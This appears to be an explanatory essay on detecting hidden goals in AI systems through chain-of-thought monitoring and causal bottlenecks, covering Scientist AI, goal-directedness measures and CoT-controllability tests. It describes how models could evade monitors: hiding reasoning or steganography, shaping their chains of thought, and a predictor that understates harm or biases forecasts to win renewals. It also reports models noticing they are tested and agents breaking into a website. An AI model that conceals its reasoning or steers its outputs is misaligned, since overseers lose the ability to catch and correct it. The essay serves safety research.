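# Can a Legible Causal Model Reveal an AI System's Hidden Goals? Lessons from Chain-of-Thought Monitoring

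## What are a readable chain of thought and a causal bottleneck?

Chain-of-thought monitoring and the causal bottleneck are two methods for finding out an AI system's goals. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an overseer reads that text. In a causal bottleneck, a predictor must route every forecast through a short list of named variables with stated cause-and-effect links among them. Researchers have tried chain-of-thought monitoring on large commercial models. The causal bottleneck is still mostly a proposal, though a closely related method has a fair experimental record in medical imaging and bird identification.

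A readable chain of thought and a causal bottleneck both address the same difficulty with learned predictors. A learned predictor is a function from inputs to outputs that a computer fits to past examples. It might take a knee x-ray and output a grade of arthritis, for instance. In a neural network, the function consists of a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs match the examples. Nobody writes down the steps between input and output. The predictor's owner may know that it is accurate without knowing which features of the input it relies on, or whether its outputs serve some end besides accuracy.

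### Reasoning in text

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer or action. At first, people prompted ordinary chatbots to write one by asking them to think step by step. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that do it by default. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a well-rewarded final answer.

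Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this change matters for safety. When a chatbot writes out its reasoning on request, training pushes that reasoning to look helpful and harmless, just as it does the rest of the chatbot's output. A reasoning model trained with the pure form of the method is rewarded only for its final answer. The text before the answer can therefore contain things that training would have punished in the answer, including an intention to cheat.

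A CoT monitor is a person or model that reads the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour or the intent behind it. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated monitor that flags suspicious cases so that the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. In one of their examples, a model follows instructions planted in a web page and writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The transfer alone might look routine, but a monitor that reads this sentence can tell that the instruction came from the website.

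OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations across 24 environments to test how much reading a model's chain of thought adds to watching its behaviour. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent exploited a flaw in its scoring or relied on a hint. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. However, monitorability was very low on one task about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI built these tests, ran them largely on its own models, and acknowledges that they may lack realism. Access to the chain of thought probably does help monitors, but the scores are a poorer guide to how often a monitor would catch misbehaviour outside staged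 tests.

### Causal graphs and interventions

The second method takes its form from causal modelling. A causal graph is a set of variables connected by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The knob sets the gas level, from 0 for off to 3 for high. The gas level and the igniter together determine the flame, and the flame and the presence of meat on the grill determine how well the meat cooks. Each dependence has an equation, such as Flame = Gas level × Igniter, where the igniter is 1 when someone presses it and 0 otherwise.

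Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaving the other equations unchanged. Suppose the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and the steak is heading for well done. If someone then forces the flame to low by other means, the steak comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows. By contrast, seeing a low flame that nobody has tampered with is evidence that the gas is low too. An intervention can therefore show whether one variable depends on another, while observation might show only that the two go together.

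### A forecast that passes through one variable

A causal bottleneck is a set of named variables with stated causal links through which every prediction must pass. Write X for the input and Z for the values of the variables. Then

Z = f(X), prediction = g(Z).

The encoder f sets the variables from the input X, and the decoder g computes the prediction from those variables alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a non-agentic question-answerer that would also rest on explicit causal theories.

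A toy case makes this concrete. An electricity company buys forecasts of whether a power line will fail tomorrow. The predictor takes in weather readings, and its bottleneck holds a single variable, Storm, whose value is the probability of a storm. The decoder has two fixed numbers. If there is a storm the line fails with probability 0.30, and if there is none it fails with probability 0.05. On the day in question an honest reading of the weather gives P(storm) = 0.20, so the forecast is

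0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10.

Anyone can check that sum and intervene on it. Setting Storm to 1 by hand raises the forecast to 0.30, and setting it to 0 lowers it to 0.05. This predictor can't give a forecast outside that range, whatever the encoder does with the weather readings.

Only part of the diagram describes causes in the world. The link from Storm to failure does, because storms bring down power lines. The encoder's step is an inference from effect to cause. An approaching storm makes the barometer fall, and the encoder infers the storm from the barometer. Finding the link from Storm to failure sensible therefore doesn't tell a reader whether 0.20 was a fair reading of the weather.

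### The concept bottleneck model

Most of the experimental evidence on such designs comes from the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, named and studied systematically. The model first predicts a list of concepts that people have specified, then predicts the target from those concepts alone. (Koh and colleagues write g for the first step and f for the second. The opposite lettering, with f as encoder, is that of Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*.)

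Koh and colleagues tested whether a model loses accuracy when it has to predict human-readable concepts first and base its answer on them. They built one such model to grade arthritis in about 36,000 knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird from photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than an unrestricted network. On the birds, they misidentified between 19.9 and 24.3 per cent of the photographs, depending on how the researchers trained them, compared with 17.5 per cent for an unrestricted network. Experts already had a good vocabulary for what matters in both tasks, so we can't infer much from these results about how much accuracy a bottleneck would lose in a domain without one.

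The design also lets a user intervene. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that one value, and the grade changes accordingly. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. They note that this intervention changes the model's value for a concept, not the patient's knee. The concepts also don't have to cause the target. In their example, swelling accompanies severe arthritis without causing it. A concept bottleneck model can use that correlation for prediction, even though reducing the swelling would do nothing for the arthritis. The main difference in a causal bottleneck is that its links are meant to describe real causes and effects. Results on concept bottlenecks are therefore direct evidence about whether named variables can be accurate and keep their meaning, but only indirect evidence about whether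 stated causal links are true.

How much information a variable can carry also depends on whether the model is hard or soft. In what Ragkousis and Parbhoo call a hard model, the decoder receives only a yes or no for each concept, while in a soft model it receives a probability. The storm forecaster has to be soft because rounding 0.20 down to "no storm" would make it forecast 0.05, which is half the correct probability.

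The early versions of these models also needed someone to label every concept in every training example. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on organising concepts into hierarchies, describes how models trained on paired images and captions have since removed that requirement. This made concept bottlenecks much easier to build. The meaning of a variable now depends on an association that another network has learned between pictures and phrases, instead of on an expert's label.

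### Where the two methods meet

A chain of thought and a causal bottleneck both put something readable between input and output, in the hope that whatever drives the output will have to appear there. Korbak and colleagues even describe the chain of thought as a latent variable in the model's computation, which is close to what Z is in a bottleneck. They differ in form. The model writes a chain of thought in sequence, with each word depending on those before it. Its length and subject can vary with the problem, so a consideration that nobody foresaw can appear in it. A bottleneck has the same variables and links for every input, and only the values change. This makes it far easier to check and manipulate, but a consideration without its own variable can't appear under its own name.

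### Predicting consequences and choosing them

Both methods are supposed to reveal hidden goals. A hidden goal is a disposition to choose outputs for effects on the world that designers did not specify and the outputs do not state. A goal in this sense need not involve wishes or feelings. A system with a goal picks its outputs to bring about consequences, which is different from only predicting them, though both kinds of system can share much of the same machinery. *Math for AI safety* (2026) separates an agent's world-model, which includes a rule for how actions change the state of the world, from its utility, which ranks the possible courses of events. A pure predictor might have an excellent world-model, including detailed knowledge of what its own forecasts will cause, but no utility to guide its choice of outputs.

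*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents from other systems by whether they would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a plug designed for the job, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their positive example is a mouse that starts in the middle of an icy strip of three squares. It ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone reverses the odds of where the cheese is and the mouse can learn of the change, it starts going left.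 That shift is the evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

It is harder to say whether a thermostat is an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep operating as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same of a trained network whose weights no longer change. This matters for predictors because, if training had favoured forecasts that won contracts, the finished forecaster could lean towards such forecasts without computing anything about contracts when it runs.

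Influence alone is not a sign of a hidden goal, because forecasts often change what they forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) represents this as a causal graph in which the features of a case affect the outcome partly through the prediction. Sometimes people want a prediction so that they can change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions medical predictions that doctors want in order to prevent the illness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning from steering, and a predictor can do both if people act on its forecasts.

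The power-line forecaster has such an opening if the line's operator uses the forecast to decide both whether to do maintenance and whether to renew the predictor's contract. The operator does both only if the forecast reaches 0.15. The honest forecast is 0.10, so the operator does nothing and the contract lapses. For the forecast to reach 0.15, the probability of Storm would have to be 0.40, and a predictor trying to win renewals could overstate it. Kenton and colleagues' criterion suggests testing for this by changing the renewal rule, since the contract doesn't affect whether the line fails. Changing the maintenance rule would prove little, because repairs do affect whether the line fails and an honest forecast should take account of them. If changing only the renewal rule and then retraining the system changed its forecasts for the same weather, that would be good evidence that the system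 had been choosing forecasts for their effect.

A goal detector is a procedure that inspects a trace or bottleneck and reports whether the system is choosing its outputs for their effects. A CoT monitor that looks for intent is one example, and a person who checks the value of Storm against the weather readings might be another. A detector can miss a system that is doing this or wrongly flag one that isn't. A mention of the contract in a chain of thought may only be part of a correct prediction of what the operator will do, and a storm probability of 0.40 may be an ordinary forecasting error.

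## How could an explicit causal model expose a hidden goal?

A hidden goal matters only if it changes what a predictor outputs, and in a causal bottleneck there are few places where it can do so. Take the power-line forecaster on the day when the honest forecast is 0.10 and the operator will renew the contract only if the forecast reaches 0.15. The decoder works from Storm and two fixed numbers, so one of the three has to change. The encoder could report a storm probability of 0.40 instead of 0.20. Or Storm could stay at 0.20 while the model overstates how often storms bring down the line, with 0.55 in place of 0.30:

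0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15.

Failing that, the chance of failure in calm weather would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.11.

Each of these is a claim about the world that someone can check. The operator's records show how often the line has failed in storms, and other forecasters have their own figures for tomorrow's weather. In an ordinary neural network, the same distortion would be somewhere among millions of unlabeled numbers. The best argument for the method is that the reader only has to check a short list of claims, without guessing the goal or understanding the network.

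### Three conditions

The argument works only if three conditions hold.

The weather readings must affect the forecast only through the causal model. If the forecast can also use the readings directly, it can come out at 0.15 while Storm and both links keep their honest values. A reader would notice that those values don't produce 0.15 in a model this small, but probably wouldn't in one with hundreds of variables and a neural network for a decoder.

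Each variable must track what its label describes. Suppose training has produced an encoder that adds 0.20 to Storm whenever the contract is due for renewal. The variable is still labeled Storm, but its value now depends on the contract as well as the weather. Someone could discover this by comparing Storm with other forecasts over many days, but would miss it if they trusted the label.

An explicit causal model can expose a hidden goal only if acting on the goal requires values or links that a reader would flag. If there is no side path and the labels are accurate, the contract can affect the forecast only through a false link or a variable that is openly about the contract. A link from "contract due for renewal" to line failure is easy to flag, because a pending renewal doesn't cause power lines to fail. But if the goal were to get more maintenance done, it would need a variable that an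 honest forecast also needs, since repairs do affect the line. That variable would look normal, so the reader would have to judge whether the numbers attached to it were right.

If all three conditions hold, any goal that changes the forecasts leaves evidence that a reader can find. If one fails, a reader may still discover the goal, but the bottleneck no longer guarantees that the evidence is there. CoT monitoring depends on the same conditions, applied to sentences instead of variables.

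### What a goal looks like in causal terms

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, which the decisions are supposed to promote. In an example from *Agent Incentives* (2021), a system chooses whether to show a user political posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how much the user clicks. If the system picks posts to get clicks, changing the user's opinions may be a means to that end. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives two conditions for an event to be an instrumental goal of this kind: the agent can cause it, and it increases the agent's reward.

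The power-line forecaster can cause a renewal, but we don't know whether renewals are anything like a reward for it, and the graph can't settle that. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal by showing that no path leads from the decision through the event to the utility, but it can't prove that a system has one.

Kenton and colleagues settle what the diagram leaves open by asking whether the system would adapt if its actions had different consequences. In their graph, every ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. For the mouse on the ice, the mechanism variables are its decision rule, the chance of slipping and the odds of the cheese being on each side. The mouse switches sides when the cheese odds are reversed, so the graph has an arrow from those odds to the decision rule. A hidden goal in the forecaster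 would appear as an arrow from the operator's renewal rule to the rule that produces the forecasts.

The bottleneck models storms and power lines, whereas the goal explains why the system reports the values it does, so the bottleneck doesn't contain that arrow. Setting Storm to 1 by hand shows how the forecast depends on Storm, but not why the encoder reported 0.40. To learn that, someone would have to change the renewal rule and retrain the system. A person who only reads the bottleneck has to infer the goal from a wrong value or a strange link.

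MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a score. On their definition, a decision is goal-directed towards some utility to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it optimises that utility. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. They compare this mouse with a model mouse that pursues the cheese with some degree of reliability, β, and is otherwise as random as possible. The model mouse moves towards the cheese with probability

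e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

Setting β to ln 2 makes this 0.8, which is the best fit. The score is the average log-probability that the model gives to the real mouse's moves, minus what a coin toss would achieve:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would get the same score, because under this measure consistent avoidance is equally unlikely to be an accident. Random movement scores 0, and a decision also scores 0 for any utility it can't affect.

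One of their theorems strengthens the case for reading a causal model. Suppose the forecaster is steering the operator's spending next year, and its forecast carries no further information about that spending once we know the operator's decision tomorrow. The forecaster must then score at least as high for tomorrow's decision as for next year's spending. An investigator can therefore test a nearer step like this one, which gives at least as much evidence, without working out the final goal.

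However, the score depends heavily on which variables the investigator tests. A forecaster that steers towards renewals may get a low score if the investigator only tests for effects on repairs. At the other extreme, any system that always gives the same output for the same input can get the maximum score for producing its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A bottleneck helps by giving the investigator a list of named variables to test, but the investigator will still miss any goal whose target isn't on the list.

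Easy goals also leave less evidence than hard ones. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues scored policies that were optimal for reaching a goal region beside a cliff. When they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have done well. Similarly, if the operator renewed the contract for any forecast above 0.06, honest forecasts would usually win renewal, so a run of renewals would be very weak evidence of steering.

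The two definitions have different weaknesses. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues' method may or may not find an agent in essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller has drawn the mechanism variables separately. MacDermott and colleagues' own score describes behaviour only in the circumstances where it was measured, and two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. Kenton and colleagues' criterion seems better suited to detecting a hidden goal that might affect behaviour only rarely, because it isn't limited to behaviour already observed.

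### The Scientist AI design

Scientist AI is an attempt to build a general predictor for any question that people can put into words. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe its architecture and argue for its safety, without reporting experiments. They don't use the three conditions, but the conditions are useful for judging the design.

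Its basic units are true-or-false variables, each named by a sentence that makes a definite claim, such as "It rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030." A greeting like "Hello!" doesn't qualify, but a statement that a particular person said hello does.

Before training, a process called contextualisation sorts the raw data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements are recorded as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, which means that a named source said something at a certain time and place. When the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the record is that the society said so in 2025. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward becomes a latent variable, which nobody has observed directly and whose probability the system must infer. Because "X is true" and "someone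 said X" are separate variables, a user can ask about X without getting an imitation of the people who assert it. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

The Predictor is a neural network that takes a query and returns a probability. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad range of possible causal models and reweighting them by how well they explain the data.

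The Explainer is another trained model. For each query, it proposes a few latent statements that may be relevant to the answer, sometimes arranged in a chain or a graph, and the Predictor supplies their probabilities. For example, if the query is whether the power line will fail tomorrow, the Explainer might propose "A storm will reach the line". If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.20, the system treats it as true in about a fifth of its samples and false in the rest. It then averages the Predictor's estimates of failure across the samples, using 0.30 with a storm and 0.05 without. If two of ten samples include a storm, the average is 0.10, the same answer as the original bottleneck. When a query concerns someone's claim that X, the Explainer must include X among its statements.

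The Predictor can also answer directly, in one pass through the network and without the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare this to fast, intuitive thinking, and the Explainer's route to slow, deliberate reasoning. The direct route is a side path because it leaves nothing to read between the question and the answer. The Explainer's route can have a similar gap, because the 0.20 for the storm may itself come from a single pass. A reader could then see how that number enters the average but not how the network arrived at it.

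*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a stricter arrangement. It is a non-technical overview from LawZero, the organisation developing the system. Predictions must pass through a causal model that people can interpret, with variables that get their meaning from words that recur in many contexts. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude the direct route, which Bengio and colleagues allow. The claim that goals would be hard to hide depends on the stricter version.

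The last component is the Scaffold, a layer of inspectable code that decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 per cent, but it also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause the harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. Because this check relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, a Predictor with a hidden goal could get past it by understating the risk.

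### Preventing a goal and detecting one

The design aims first to stop goals from forming. Ordinary text is full of people pursuing their own goals, and a model that learns to continue such text may learn to imitate them. Contextualisation instead turns the text into evidence about those people. Another danger is that a predictor could act to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and then throws the game. To remove that incentive, the design requires consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what happens after the Predictor's answers are released.

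Fornasiere and colleagues introduce detection second, for the case in which the Predictor has acquired unstated preferences anyway. They expect that having to give explicit causal reasoning would make its goals harder to hide, but they don't report a test of this.

Bengio and colleagues address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model's outputs reflect what it internally represents. For example, a model might represent that a camera has been tampered with and still report what a person watching the screen would believe. They answer that Scientist AI uses the same language for observed and latent variables, so users can ask about the latent ones directly. The latent statements also affect training, so a plausible rationale that doesn't support its conclusion should incur a penalty for inconsistency. They argue that, for any knowledge the model can put into words,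 an explicitly agentic explanation should appear in the Explainer's traces, where an auditor can find it.

An agentic explanation may not appear in every sample. If it appeared in 5 per cent of them, an auditor who read twenty independent samples would have a 36 per cent chance of missing it. Reading more samples can reduce that risk.

An "agentic explanation" can be a hypothesis about the world, such as that a saboteur caused last year's power cuts, or a claim about how the Predictor selects its own outputs. The Explainer is well suited to proposing the first kind, since its job is to find statements that explain the data. Revealing a hidden goal would take the second kind, and nothing in the Explainer's definition requires it to report on the computation that produced the Predictor's numbers. A trace could therefore include the true statement that the operator renews the contract at 0.15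 without stating that this is why the storm probability is 0.40.

Bengio and colleagues concede that non-verbal internal representations could hold beliefs that never surface through the Explainer. In their account, the remaining danger is an inner optimiser, a part of the trained network that pursues its own objective and could produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue separately that Predictors that do this are rare, and they say that their safety guarantees don't require a full solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The readable statements are therefore a useful extra check in this design, but the safety case doesn't rest on them alone.

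### Objections to the plan

Sceptics doubt that a sufficiently capable predictor would remain free of goals. It might learn to change the world to suit its predictions, and it might treat accuracy as a goal and self-preservation as a means to it. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would have to reward such behaviour, and that theirs doesn't because it fits a fixed dataset. Any recorded effects of the Predictor's answers could enter only a future training run. A goal could also arise by accident, without training rewarding it. To this they reply that a dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that few of the networks at any given level of error would do so, though they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute how few.

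Forecasts that affect their own accuracy cause a different problem. Suppose that forecasting a 5 per cent chance of a bank run keeps depositors calm, making the true chance 5 per cent, while forecasting 90 per cent causes a panic, making the true chance 90 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system could choose between them for their effects without any false value in its causal model. Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the Scaffold instead of the Predictor. The Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of the event if a given figure were released, searches for figures that would prove correct, and picks among them by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. This seems the right place for the choice, though the Scaffold can choose only among the forecasts it finds, and it still needs honest answers about each.

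Outside mathematics and formal science, the Predictor's answers to factual questions might also drift back towards what people say, because most of its training data there would consist of communication acts and would seldom include a factual statement about, say, politics. The requirement to include X among the explanations of "someone said X" is meant to prevent this drift by training the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true in every field where people make them. Bengio and colleagues also expect facts to explain the data more compactly than a separate account of each speaker would, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments need to check. If it failed, the labels would no longer have their intended meaning, and the readable model would lose much of its value for detecting goals.

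Some questions may have no factual answer for the Predictor to find. For example, philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false. The design can record that someone called torture wrong without settling that dispute, and its designers don't promise that it will converge on moral truth.

Another worry is that a reader could mistake an honest Predictor's errors for signs of a goal. The Predictor will make errors because no real computer can perform exact Bayesian inference. The paper's accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computation. For real systems, the paper recommends cautious thresholds and giving no answer where uncertainty is large.

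A predictor that never acts may lose commercially to systems that run experiments and use tools. Bengio and colleagues would put those activities in the Scaffold, where people can inspect the code, and use the Predictor to evaluate the results. They haven't yet designed such an agent, and they warn that training the Predictor itself through interaction and feedback would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove.

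### Trained in, extracted or sampled

"Every prediction passes through a causal model" can describe three constructions, which offer a reader different degrees of assurance.

A bottleneck can be part of the predictor from the start of training, as in the concept bottleneck models that grade knee x-rays. If the decoder receives only the named variables, information can't bypass them. But the labels may no longer match what the variables track, because training adjusts the encoder to make the final prediction accurate. The list of variables is also fixed in advance.

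Alternatively, someone can extract a causal model from a finished predictor to describe how it behaves. This doesn't reduce the predictor's accuracy, and because training never uses the description, training can't distort its labels. But the predictor doesn't use the description to make its predictions. Suppose an analyst fits the storm model to 1,000 past forecasts and it matches 990 of them. The ten misses may be noise, or they may have occurred on the days when the contract was due for renewal. Even a perfect match on past forecasts wouldn't show what the predictor will do in situations the analyst hasn't tried. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the generator, their name for the part that proposes explanations, as drawing out causal knowledge that was only implicit in the estimator. In the same passage they call the result a bottleneck, but an extracted description is a bottleneck only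 if the system has to compute its predictions from it.

In a third construction, the Explainer's, the system samples latent statements when it answers. These statements can differ between queries, so a consideration that no designer foresaw can appear, as it can in a chain of thought. The statements contribute to the answer when the system averages over them, but how much they constrain it depends on whether the Predictor needs them. If the network can reach its answer in one pass, it could shape the probabilities of the latent statements to fit that answer, and the explanation would then follow from the conclusion it is supposed to support.

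## When does a model have to think in readable text?

The number of steps a problem takes partly determines whether a language model can solve it before writing any explanation. A model can answer an easy question in a single pass, but on a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and work from them, so the text becomes part of the calculation. Korbak and colleagues call this necessity and give it as one of two reasons to expect CoT monitoring to work. The other is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their thinking even when they don't need to.

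A model may reason in readable text out of necessity, because it can't do the computation otherwise, or out of propensity, a habit it acquired in training. Necessity should hold even for a model that would do better by concealing its reasoning. More training can change a propensity, so a monitor that relies on it is less secure. Developments in 2026 have weakened both grounds for expecting readable reasoning.

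### How much a model can work out before it writes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a fixed stack of layers. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the next token, the model works through the stack once from bottom to top. It then adds the new token to the text and starts again at the bottom. Each layer can use only results from lower layers, whether the model computed them for the current token or for earlier ones. To get a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write it as a token.

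Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can carry out one step of a calculation. The calculation has 600 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and there is no shortcut. One pass covers 100 steps, so the model needs at least six passes, and the first five produce intermediate text. A real model would probably need many more passes. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most about 17 bits of information, which isn't enough for an arbitrary six-digit number.

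The limit is on the number of steps in sequence, not the total amount of work. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but a machine that can do many sums at once can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs and repeating this with the results. A large transformer can do much of this parallel work in one pass, and it may have memorised some answers. So a problem that would take a person several pages may not require the model to write anything.

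Some hidden goals take very little reasoning to pursue. A language model in the power-line forecaster's job could probably overstate the storm risk in one pass, but it would need more steps to plan several years of renewals around who reviews the contract and what they check. The need to reason in readable text therefore protects better against elaborate schemes than against a simple bias. It offers no protection against a tendency that training has built in, because the model then does no reasoning about the contract.

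Even when a model has to reason in text, this only guarantees that the text carries something the model needs, not that it is in plain English. A model could in principle use steganography, which means hiding information inside content that looks ordinary. The argument also doesn't transfer directly to a causal bottleneck, because the encoder can do as much computation as its depth allows before it sets any variables.

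### Why models write more than they must

Propensity comes from training in which developers reward reasoning models for the final answer and not for how the text before it looks. But OpenAI points out that training could still indirectly make the text less revealing. A limit on thinking time favours shorter reasoning, and a model may earn more reward by avoiding lines of thought that tend to end in bad answers. Random drift during training could also make the text less informative.

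In a preliminary experiment, after a model had answered, OpenAI's researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. Monitors gained more when they could read the reasoning the model wrote before replying than when they could read only the reply. The models apparently included information in their chains of thought that they left out of their replies, as we would expect from propensity.

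Newer models still do this to some extent. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and looked for reasoning in which the model expressed awareness that it was being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo found such reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6 per cent at Astra's maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were weak evidence about the model's alignment. An evaluator who could see only the model's actions would have had much less reason to be cautious.

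Investigators have also relied on chains of thought after a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the research organisations Redwood Research and METR investigated. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that a lack of chain-of-thought transcripts would have greatly hindered the investigation.

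### Measuring what the text gives away

OpenAI published three types of monitorability evaluation in December 2025. In an intervention evaluation, researchers change the model's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In a process evaluation, the model solves a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in its scoring.

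OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it clears none of the honest work. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the code for the measure and most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

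Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, where it rose in the early steps and then changed little. That was reassuring, but two runs are weak evidence about what would happen in much larger ones.

Another experiment closely fits the argument about depth. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, and made the models deeper and wider as compute increased. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.) A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may write out less of its reasoning than an equally capable smaller model. OpenAI found that it could often replace a large model on a low reasoning setting with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model was easier to monitor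 and nearly as capable, but it needed more computation to answer, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each size only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

CoT controllability is how far a model can shape its chain of thought while still doing the task. In March 2026, OpenAI and its academic collaborators published CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It has more than 13,000 tasks from established benchmarks, each with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain keyword. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

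In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their chains of thought 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum from the accompanying paper, 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, possibly because OpenAI's figure covers only what it considered current frontier models. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 37.8 to 69.3 per cent of the time, so they understood the instructions. GPT-5.2, told not to use the word "XOR", wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

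Larger open-weight models scored somewhat higher on controllability, while longer reasoning lowered the scores. Reinforcement learning also lowered them, and one small mathematics model lost more than 90% of its score during training. Telling models that they were being monitored raised their scores by no more than four percentage points. These results suggested that the usual way of making models better at reasoning also made their reasoning harder to fake. But OpenAI said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and it proposed using the test as an early warning.

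### GPT-6 Astra

The warning came six months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The figure was 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. The March scores aren't directly comparable, since the September figures cover only the question-answering tasks, but the rise is far too large for that difference to explain.

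Two of OpenAI's examples show that a controllability score can leave open whether a model's control over its chain of thought would make it harder to monitor. In one, Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters while it worked out a problem about fast-moving particles. It controlled the style of its reasoning, but the whole calculation is still readable. In the other, it was told to answer a trivia question without thinking about the question in its chain of thought. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. There was probably no reasoning to write down, because the model could recall the answer in one pass. Only the second case would make monitoring much harder, and it depends on no-CoT capability, which is what a model can work out without writing intermediate reasoning.

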